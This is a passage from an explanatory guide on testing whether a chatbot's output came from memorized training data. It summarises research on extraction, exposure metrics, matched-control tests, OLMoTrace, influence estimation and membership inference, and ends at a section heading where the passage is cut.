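- Web archives. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many pages. It works best with a web address, so list the sites where the detail might have appeared, such as old employers, clubs and conferences, and look up each one.
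- Crawl indexes. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes large collections of web pages that many developers have used for training. Its index shows whether it copied a particular address and when. Some collections of training data can also be searched directly for a phrase.
- Broker listings. People-search sites often show part of a phone number or address before asking for payment, which may be enough to confirm a match.
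- Other languages and spellings. A name in Hebrew, Arabic or Russian can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a local directory may use none of them.
- Documents that search engines read badly. A scanned PDF may contain the detail only as an image, so it may be necessary to open likely files and read them.

The person concerned can often shorten all this by listing where they have ever given out the detail.

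Suppose the quick search finds 50% of existing sources and that, of the sources still missing at each later step, better phrases find 40%, archives and crawl indexes 50%, brokers 30%, and other languages 20%. The chance that all five miss an existing source is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 8%. That makes s about 0.92 and the likelihood ratio about 12, compared with 2 for the quick search alone.

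If one of these searches finds a page, its date needs checking. A page that first appeared after the chatbot's answer can't have been the source, and may have copied the detail from a news report about that answer. If the claim is that the model memorized the page, the page must also predate the end of the model's training. A dated copy in a web archive is good evidence of this. The date printed on the page is weaker evidence, because the owner may have added the detail later. The page should also contain the whole detail. Two pages that each contain only part of it are not a source, although a model could have worked the detail out from them.

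## Memorized text and how researchers prove it

If an investigator finds an old page that contains the whole detail, and the chatbot produces the detail again in a clean retest, memorization is a good explanation. But the match alone doesn't prove it, because a capable model can complete a surprising amount of text it has never seen. To prove memorization, researchers need a comparison with text from outside the training data, so they first have to know what that data contains.

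### Planted secrets

Researchers can be sure that a text is in the training data by adding it themselves. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a language model on the combined text, and then tested whether the model had memorized the number.

The sentence's probability alone could not show whether the model had memorized it. A good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data contained only the second. So the researchers computed the probability of the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and ranked the results. The planted number came first, with about 15 times the probability of the next number, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

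They turned this rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If a model ranks a billion possible secrets, the secret in first place has an exposure of about 30, the one in thousandth place has an exposure of about 20, and the one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses someone needs to find the secret by trying the possibilities in the model's order.

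A user might never see a secret even if it has maximum exposure. In this experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Letting the model continue from that phrase would probably have produced a wrong number, but somebody who already knew the first few digits could have got the rest.

The researchers also tried to recover real secrets. A US regulator had released emails from the energy company Enron, some of which contained credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent such a number, and could check every result against the emails. They recovered three of the ten secrets.

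Those models were each trained on a few megabytes of text. The researchers also planted phrases of random words in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which learns from billions of word sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which made it roughly 1,000 times as probable as another random phrase but still very unlikely to appear. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace. Daniel Abraham's phone number, which appeared online once as far as anyone knows, is more like those rare phrases than like the number in the financial news.

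### What GPT-2 had memorized

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues looked for memorized text that nobody had planted in the training data. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages, and used six measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorized.

The better measures compared GPT-2's probability for a passage with another estimate of how predictable the passage was. One such estimate came from zlib, a program that compresses files. "I love you" repeated twenty times has a high probability under GPT-2, but it also compresses very well, so its high probability isn't suspicious. A passage that has a high probability but compresses poorly is a much better candidate for memorized text. In one batch, the researchers confirmed memorization in 59 of the 100 passages they chose with the help of zlib,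 but in only 9 of the 100 they chose by GPT-2's probability alone.

The researchers first searched Google for an exact match to a substantial part of each of the 1,800 candidates. OpenAI then looked for the passages in GPT-2's training data. These checks confirmed that 604 candidates, about a third, were memorized. For the best combination of methods, the share was 67%. These percentages cover only candidates that the researchers had selected because they looked memorized. The 604 passages make up about 0.1% of everything GPT-2 wrote, though the true share of memorized text is probably higher because the researchers inspected so few passages.

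The confirmed passages included contact details for 16 private individuals and a random 36-character identifier that occurred in just one training document. Some of the text had since disappeared from the web. GPT-2 also produced several working web addresses whose source the researchers could not find. They didn't count these as memorized, which is a good practice for anyone investigating a striking output, because a detail can be specific and correct and still have an unknown origin.

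Text that appears in only one document may still be repeated many times within it. The researchers found a page that repeated certain web addresses, and had GPT-2 try 10,000 times to produce them. Of the addresses they reported, the largest version of GPT-2 produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times on the page and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. Anyone who says a number appeared on only one page should therefore check how often it appeared there.

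Memorized fragments of training data can also combine into a false statement. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real 2013 murder but wrongly identified the killer as someone who died in a 2016 nightclub shooting.

### ChatGPT and other commercial models

Outsiders can't search ChatGPT's training data for a passage, because OpenAI doesn't publish it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers in this position usually compare the model's outputs with other large collections of text. A long match is good evidence that the passage was also in the training data, but the lack of a match proves little.

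In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from models whose weights are available. They also found an attack that made ChatGPT produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. The normal rate is the relevant one for an ordinary user's report.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. Here the check was easy, because they could compare the output with the book. They counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered these shares:

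| Model | Company | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its 4% may mostly reflect that refusal. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

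### The matched comparison

If a model outputs nearly all of a novel, we don't need statistics to tell that it has memorized the book. It is harder to tell whether a model has memorized a single sentence or a phone number. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general test for such cases.

They start with the generation probability, the probability that the model continues a prompt with exactly a given sequence of tokens. As with the phone number earlier, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it falls quickly as text gets longer. At 0.9 per token, it drops from about 35% for 10 tokens to about 0.5% for 50, so no fixed number can count as "high" for every text.

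Reproducing a training passage does not prove memorization either. Cooper and colleagues showed this by giving a model passages and asking it to repeat them. It repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data exactly, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages it had never seen, because it was copying them from the prompt.

The test therefore needs controls, which are non-members chosen in the same way as the candidate text and matching it in source, format and length. The tester scores the candidate and the N controls by the same procedure, for example by generation probability, and calculates a p-value:

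p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate is one more unseen text like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking above all the controls is 1 in N + 1.

| Controls scoring at least as high | p with 19 controls | p with 999 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
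| 4 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

With 19 controls, p can't go below 0.05, however far ahead the candidate is. A tester who wants stronger evidence needs more controls. The tester also has to decide beforehand how low p must be, and allow for the number of details tested. If 100 unseen details are tested against 19 controls each, about five will reach 0.05 by luck.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights whose training data anyone can inspect. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, let it continue with the most probable token at every step, and checked whether the continuation matched the original exactly.

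| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Matched unseen passages reproduced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 |

The percentages for unseen passages include the extra 1 in the p-value formula, so the 0.04% means one passage out of 5,000. That passage contained older text that was in the training data.

The last column works as a likelihood ratio. If the model correctly continues one of these passages for 10 tokens, the odds that the passage was in its training data rise about fourfold. For 50 tokens, they rise at least 18-fold. When the continuation was one token long, the model was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones, so a correct answer was almost no evidence that the passage was in the training data.

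The researchers also repeated the test using generation probabilities instead of a yes-or-no result, allowing one false alarm per thousand unseen passages. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, because the model could also predict some unseen continuations of that length with near certainty. A 50-token continuation needed only about nine in a million, because almost no unseen passage reached even that probability.

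### Memorized but practically impossible to extract

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison. They took four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book by the same author published after the training cutoff. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer book. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Then they found the 50-token passage in the newer book with the highest generation probability and counted a passage in the older book as memorized only if its probability was higher. This method gives no p-value, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples.

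For *The Da Vinci Code*, that threshold was about 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of roughly 0.38 per token. Passages above it covered 68.5% of the book. The same method counted just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) as memorized and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, even though it was also in the training data.

Most of this text would never appear in an answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, you would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. The researchers therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number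 of attempts.

A striking passage from an ordinary conversation is probably not one of these nearly impossible sequences. If it came from the weights, the model should usually produce it again within a reasonable number of attempts in the same context. Context can matter a great deal. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 digits right.

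### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu and colleagues seem to have found a serious problem for all such tests. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences from the training data that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. Then they deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained new models on the remaining data. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

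These sequences were now non-members under a common definition, which counts a text as a member only if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) of a chosen length with the training data. When the researchers used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the new models still completed about 1% of the sequences.

Liu and colleagues traced the remaining completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and predictable patterns such as counting. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate should count as part of the training data, because the model has seen essentially the same content. If the training data contain a famous passage with one comma missing, a model that completes the standard version has still memorized it. They also argue that Liu and colleagues left such near-duplicates in the text they treated as unseen, so many of their apparent counterexamples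 are cases of memorization.

This reply works well for the near-duplicates. Predictable patterns don't undermine the matched comparison either, since a model that can count will complete unseen counting sequences as well as ones it has seen. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and Percy Liang is an author of both papers.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to answer in this way. They built training sets that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with a target text, and a model trained on them could still complete the target exactly. Some of these sets consisted of many shorter fragments of the target. The model clearly learned the target from such a set, even though no single text in it need be a near-duplicate. But someone needed the full text to make the fragments, so the model did not arrive at the text independently.

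Anyone judging a user's report should be careful with denials. A company may truthfully say that it never trained a model on a certain document, even though the training data contained an earlier draft or an email that quoted most of it. Someone with access to the training data should therefore search for near matches as well as exact ones.

### Why failing the test proves so little

Failing the test does not show that a text was absent from the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, with one false alarm allowed per thousand, only about 2.7% of the 50-token continuations from the training data passed.

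About 99.9% of unseen passages fail. A failure therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / 0.973, or about 1.03, in favour of "unseen", which barely changes the odds. A pass gives a likelihood ratio of 0.027 / 0.001, or about 27, in favour of "in the training data".

A model may fail to reproduce a text because it never memorized it or because the tester used the wrong prompt. Carlini and colleagues tried to get GPT-2 to repeat 273 memorized passages using the few words of web text that had first led to each one, but it repeated none reliably. It repeated nearly all of them when the researchers supplied everything that had preceded the memorized part. A model may also refuse, as GPT-4.1 did when asked to continue Harry Potter, and a refusal reveals little about what the weights contain. A company accused of training on a document therefore can't clear itself by showing that its chatbot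 fails to recite it.

### Testing a user's report

Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. The details in users' reports, such as a name, a date or a phone number, are nearly always shorter. A short detail can still be excellent evidence if it is hard to guess, as a random 36-character identifier is. A product's release month is poor evidence because there are only twelve possibilities. The Wikipedia percentages can't be applied to phone numbers or code names, so each kind of detail needs its own controls.

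Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a firm's unreleased product has the code name Juniper. When the same question is run 200 times in clean sessions, the model answers "Juniper" 12 times. Two comparisons are useful here.

The first changes the detail. Before looking at the answers, the investigator writes down 19 other plausible code names, then counts how often each appears in the same 200 runs. Suppose "Willow" appears 15 times, "Cedar" 12 times, and the rest less often. Two controls appeared at least as often as Juniper, so p = (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. The model seems to have been guessing tree names, including Juniper.

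Even if Juniper had beaten all 19, the resulting p-value of 0.05 would be unreliable. The formula assumes that a non-member candidate was chosen in the same way as the controls, but the investigator chose to test Juniper because the model had already produced it. A name that the model tends to produce for every product will beat most invented names, and sooner or later it will be correct for some firm by coincidence.

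The second comparison avoids most of this problem by asking the same question about 19 similar firms and counting how often the model answers "Juniper" for each. If it does so about 12 times in 200 for several of them, there is no evidence of a special link between Juniper and the first firm. If it answers "Juniper" 60 times for the first firm and no more than 10 times for any other, p is again 0.05, but now there is evidence of a real link, which the model may have memorized or worked out from public hints.

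In Fernando's case, changing the digits would probably show that Gemini gives his number a higher probability than most others. That would not show which of the two specialists is right, since a number could have a high probability whether it came from a web page or was simply one the model tends to generate. Changing the business would be more informative. His callers wanted several unrelated businesses, which already suggests that the number is not tied to one company. If Gemini also gave the number for invented businesses, an old directory entry for a particular shop would be a less likely explanation.

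A few precautions make the controls more reliable:

- Use details that the model cannot have seen. They can be invented, or they can date from after its training data ended. A newly assigned phone number may be a bad choice, because a previous owner may have published it.
- Match the controls to the candidate in format, language and how well known the subject is. An obscure workshop is a poor control for a national bank.
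- Give every question equally helpful hints. If the candidate's prompt contains a fax number that nearly gives away the answer, as in the study of phone numbers described earlier, a fair control needs an equally similar one.
- Count near misses only if the rule is fixed in advance and applies to the controls too. A ten-digit number has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one digit, so accepting any of them makes a lucky match much easier.

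Mistakes in choosing controls can bias the result in either direction. If some controls were in the training data, they may score too high and hide real memorization. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing 12 such passages from the 5,000 controls raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate, an ordinary guess can look like memorization.

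When a model's weights are available, the investigator can directly compute the probability that the model will generate a detail and compare it with the probabilities for thousands of controls. Commercial chatbots usually show only their answers, so the investigator has to count answers over many runs. A detail with a probability of one in a million will then look the same as one with a probability of zero.

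### Shared errors

Sometimes the best evidence that a model memorized a document is that it repeats the document's mistakes. A model can often work out a correct fact from other facts, or guess it because it is the sensible answer, but neither explains why it would repeat an odd error from one particular document.

Suppose an unpublished laboratory report lists a melting point of 371 °C as 317 °C because somebody swapped two digits. A model that reasons from published chemistry should answer something close to 371, so an answer of 317 in a clean retest makes copying much more likely. If a model that had memorized the report would give the wrong figure 80% of the time, and other models would give it 0.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 160. If the model also repeats an unrelated error from the report, and that error has a likelihood ratio of 40, the combined ratio is 160 × 40 = 6,400.

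The number planted in the training data in *The Secret Sharer* was good evidence for the same reason. Nothing about the world made 281265017 a better answer than any other nine-digit number, so the model could only have learned to prefer it from that data.

If many people make an error, a model's repeating it is weaker evidence that the model saw the document. A common misspelling of a supplier's name could come from any of hundreds of pages. The investigator should list the document's errors before questioning the model, and leave them out of the prompts. It also helps to check how often the model makes the same mistake when asked about similar documents.

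The report and the model's output may also share an earlier source. If the laboratory copied 317 from an old public data sheet, the model may have learned the error from that sheet without training on the report. An error that the report's author introduced is therefore much better evidence that the model copied the report than one taken from an earlier source. A correct value from the model is only weak evidence against copying, because the model may have memorized the report and still output the figure that appears in hundreds of other sources.

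## Tools that search or infer training data

Shared errors and matched comparisons help once an investigator has a particular document in mind. Often the investigator has only the chatbot's answer and must look for a source in the training data. Anyone can search the training data of the few models whose developers have published all of it. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, outsiders can only infer what the data contains.

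### How OLMoTrace searches a training corpus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which takes an answer from one of these models and finds the parts that occur word for word in that data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

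Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index made by a search engine called infini-gram. The index puts every suffix of the corpus in alphabetical order. A suffix is the text from some token to the end. If the whole corpus were "call the shop and call the bank", the sorted suffixes would be:

- and call the bank
- bank
- call the bank
- call the shop and call the bank
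- shop and call the bank
- the bank
- the shop and call the bank

Suppose a model writes "call the school". In this list, its text would go between "call the bank" and "call the shop and call the bank". One of the two neighbours always has the longest possible match, so the software only has to compare the model's text with those two to find that the match is "call the". Even with trillions of suffixes, it can find the right place in about 40 steps by halving the remaining list at each step.

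OLMoTrace then processes an answer in five steps:

1. From each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that occurs in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, and it doesn't let a run cross the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the rarest runs. To measure rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the training data. It keeps the runs with the lowest products, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
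3. For each of these runs, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores how many distinctive words a document shares with the question and answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

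The researchers also asked an expert to rate the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). In an early version, the top document averaged 1.90 and the first five averaged 1.43. They then used GPT-4o as the rater while they adjusted the settings, and the final version scored 1.82 and 1.50. By GPT-4o's ratings, 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, and the rest were off topic or too general.

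OLMoTrace covered three OLMo models at launch. In November 2025, Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3, whose main training mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, as Willison (2025) reported in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. The code is open, so other developers could run it on their own training data, but Ai2's service can't trace an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini.

### What a match shows

In one of the paper's examples, on fact checking, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found those words in the training data. The user can open the document, see which website it came from and decide whether to trust it. The match doesn't make the statement true, since the training data also contains many false statements.

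In another example, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a model's story in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the model didn't invent the phrase, but it is a well-known line from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and the model could have learned it from many different pages.

Claims about the tool have often gone further. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, users can determine whether an answer comes from memorized knowledge, creative combination or pure hallucination. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told reporters that the tool turns "a black box to a glass box" (GeekWire). Ai2 (2025) wrote in a newsletter that the tool traces outputs "back to their source".

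The table compares what may really have happened with what a user of OLMoTrace might see.

| Where the detail came from | What OLMoTrace might show |
|---|---|
| The model copied it word for word from a document | That document, or others containing the same words |
| The model learned it from a document but paraphrased or translated it | No match for the detail |
| The model worked it out from several documents | Matches for some of the pieces, or none |
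| The model made it up | Matches for the stock phrases around it |
| The model made it up and it happens to be true | The same, or a chance match in an unrelated document |

When a user sees matches for ordinary phrases but none for the striking detail, any of the last four rows could apply. The Decoder's claim is therefore wrong as a general description. The paper warns users not to treat the documents as the cause of the output, or even as evidence that it is true.

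When Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, it wrongly stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which it had found in a document about someone called Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw was related to him. A user who took highlighting as a sign of memorized knowledge would have trusted a made-up biography.

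A match from OLMoTrace is more convincing when the matching text is unusual. The Decoder describes a case in which a model misstated its own knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and OLMoTrace found the same mistake in examples from a late stage of training. Few other documents would lead a model to make that error. Jiacheng Liu, the paper's lead author, told VentureBeat that Ai2 had used the tool to find that some of its late-stage training data was poor.

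OLMoTrace shows only selected runs of matching text, so someone investigating a phone number or a code name should search for the detail itself. Infini-gram can count how often a string occurs in a corpus it has indexed. Trying several spellings and formats can help, as it does in a web search.

### Estimating a document's influence

Even if a training document contains the same rare detail as the answer, it may not have affected the answer. Researchers use influence estimation to predict how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that document. Measuring this directly would require a complete training run for each document, so they estimate the effect from an existing model.

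They use gradients. The gradient of a text contains one number for each of the model's weights, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the probability of the text. A document scores highly if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. In its usual form, the estimate for a document z and an answer q is:

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

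g(z) and g(q) are the two gradients. H describes how the model's average training error curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. For large models H is too big to compute in full, so practical methods approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with language models.

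Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this approach on a large scale at Google DeepMind. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they selected ten passages with their influence method, TrackStar, and ten with BM25 keyword search. Then they measured two things:

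| | Keyword search | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for which the ten passages included one that stated the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a passage | 0.83 percentage points | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. For instance, when the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage with the highest influence score was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities.

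An investigator may therefore find a page that states a striking detail but contributed little to the answer. The difference between the two kinds of passage shrank as models grew and trained on more text, so it may be smaller in today's commercial models, though it was still clear in the largest model the researchers tested. Their measure of influence shows what happens when the model sees a passage again, so it may understate the influence of a passage the model has already learned thoroughly.

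Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and found about 660 facts that it had learned, judging by whether it picked the right answer from a list. They then removed the sentences that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", along with many sentences that contained only one, and trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model failed on 261 facts but still got about 400 right. Some relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, but the result suggests that a model can often produce a correct fact without having been trained on a sentence that states it.

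For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text, the researchers checked the influence method's ten top-ranked sentences. Only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one.

Leaving out one document at a time can also give a misleading answer. If a clinic's phone number appears on a hundred pages, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each page would seem to have had no influence. The method works much better for a number that appears on only one page, because a model trained without that page would have nothing to learn those digits from.

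*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found that word-overlap methods and gradient methods ranked documents very differently. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody could pick whichever method supports their claim. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

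### Searching open data for a closed model's source

Influence estimation needs both the model's weights and its training data, so outsiders can't use it on the main commercial chatbots. They can still search open collections of training data, which may overlap with the data used to train those chatbots.

A chatbot gave out Yael Eiger's phone number, which she had shared only once, for a workshop. A search for the number found nothing in the search tool of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models and training sets. The tool therefore had no record of the number, at least in the form searched for. We can infer very little from this about the chatbot's training data, because its developer may have used other crawls, newer ones or licensed data.

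The formula for a failed web search also applies here. Suppose that, if the number were in the chatbot's training data, there would be a 20% chance of also finding it with the open tool. Finding nothing would then give a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in favour of the number not being in the training data. An investigator who started at even odds would lower the probability that the number was there only from 50% to 44%.

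Finding the number would have been more useful, because it would have shown that a crawler had copied the number at some point, so other developers could easily have it too. The chatbot could still have gotten its answer from a web search.

### Membership inference

A different approach, called membership inference, gives a text a score based on how the model responds to it, and classifies the text as part of the training data if the score is above some threshold. Most methods need the model's token probabilities, which commercial chatbots usually hide.

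Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a method that needs only the model's answers. It works like this:

1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue. Repeat this 50 or 100 times.
2. For each continuation, calculate what share of the document's real second half it covers, counting only matching runs of at least some minimum length.
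3. Combine these shares into one score, for example by taking the highest.
4. Compare the score with a threshold set in advance.

Suppose the real second half has 200 words, and one continuation reproduces a run of 12 of them and a separate run of 8. If the minimum run length is 5 words, both runs count, and the coverage is 20 / 200 = 10%.

Researchers usually judge such methods by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hallinan and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on two sets of Wikipedia texts. In the first, the presumed members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles written after March 1, 2024. In the second, they compared old and new versions of the same articles.

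| Model | AUC, old articles against new articles | AUC, old and new versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |

For the three newer models, most of the apparent success disappears when members and non-members cover the same subjects. A model can more easily continue an article about a familiar event from 2012 than one about an event that happened after its training, whether or not it trained on that article. The second comparison may be too strict, however, because a new version of an article can keep sentences from the old one, so some non-members contain text the model trained on.

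Critics had already found the same problem in many earlier studies. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores were much higher when the non-members came from a later period than the members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das and colleagues, 2024) tested simple classifiers that used clues such as dates and vocabulary and had no access to the model. These classifiers beat the best reported membership inference methods on all eight published test sets examined, so those methods' results on these sets do not show that they can detect training data.

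*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes another experiment, which compared older and newer Wikipedia articles, none of which the model had trained on. Existing methods still separated the two groups, which would have led an investigator to accuse the developer of training on the older one.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues. They matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and used infini-gram to exclude non-members that overlapped too much with the OLMo 2 models' training data. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, some methods' scores changed by as much as 0.42.

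An AUC of 0.68 means that membership in the training data leaves a trace on average, but one too weak to decide most individual cases. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this trace under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They could then compare their model with Ai2's original, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced parts.

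The main test caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents it had not seen. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If an investigator initially thought there was a 20% chance that a document was in the training data, a positive result would raise this to about 49%, and a negative result would hardly change it. A refined version of the test caught 8.8%, but it requires a second copy of the model trained without the document, which no outsider investigating a commercial chatbot has.

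The test was much stronger when the model had seen a document repeatedly. It caught most scientific papers in the training data once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Combining documents also helped, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with hundreds of articles can therefore hope for a much clearer answer than someone with one unpublished report. The publisher would still need comparable articles that the model had not seen, and a closely related model for comparison.

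Finding that a report was in a chatbot's training data also doesn't establish that a figure came from it, since the chatbot may have taken the figure from a search result.

### What only the developer can check

The developer of a commercial chatbot could settle many of these questions directly. It alone has access to three kinds of record:

- The training corpus. The developer can search every stage of the data, including licensed text and users' chats, for the detail and for near-duplicates, paraphrases and translations of the document. It can also check whether the document arrived before training ended.
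- The logs. If the company still has them, they can show which model answered, whether it ran a search or opened a file, and whether a fault mixed up two users' data.
- The product's inputs. The developer can reconstruct the full context behind an answer.

A developer with the model's weights can also run a matched comparison using exact probabilities. These methods may not give an answer, because the developer may no longer have the logs, and finding the document in the corpus would show only that the model could have learned the detail from it.

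Companies usually give outsiders a short statement instead of the records. How strong that statement is as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would deny training on a document 95% of the time if the document was not in its data, and 50% of the time if it was, perhaps because it had searched only for exact copies. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, which is weak evidence. If the company specifies which data it searched and lets an outside expert repeat the search, the chance of a denial when the document was in the data might fall to 5%, which would raise the ratio to 19.

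Google's remark that Fernando's number might be a hallucination is weak evidence because it only raised a possibility and cited no records. OpenAI's statement about the logins to Chase Whiteside's account was more specific, but outsiders couldn't check it. An admission deserves more weight than a denial because companies have little reason to invent their own leaks. This is partly why OpenAI's account of its 2023 bug is credible.

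A developer could also let an outside auditor search its training data without publishing it. The auditor would need some assurance that the search index was complete, and could test it by searching for long passages that the model can recite, such as the chapters of novels that researchers have extracted from commercial models. If those passages were missing, failing to find a private document in the index would be little evidence that the model hadn't been trained on it.

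## True details the model worked out from public parts

Even a complete search of the training data may find no document that contains a striking detail, although the detail is true. The model may instead have worked the detail out from other information. This recombination takes three main forms:

- Pattern filling: the model applies a regular format to a new case, such as a company's style of email address to an employee's name.
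- Attribute inference: the model works out something about a person from indirect clues, such as the city they live in.
- Derivation: the model reaches a new result by reasoning, such as the proof of a theorem.

Derivation is the hardest to tell apart from a leak, because a theorem a model proved on its own can be identical to one in someone's private draft.

### An email address that appears nowhere

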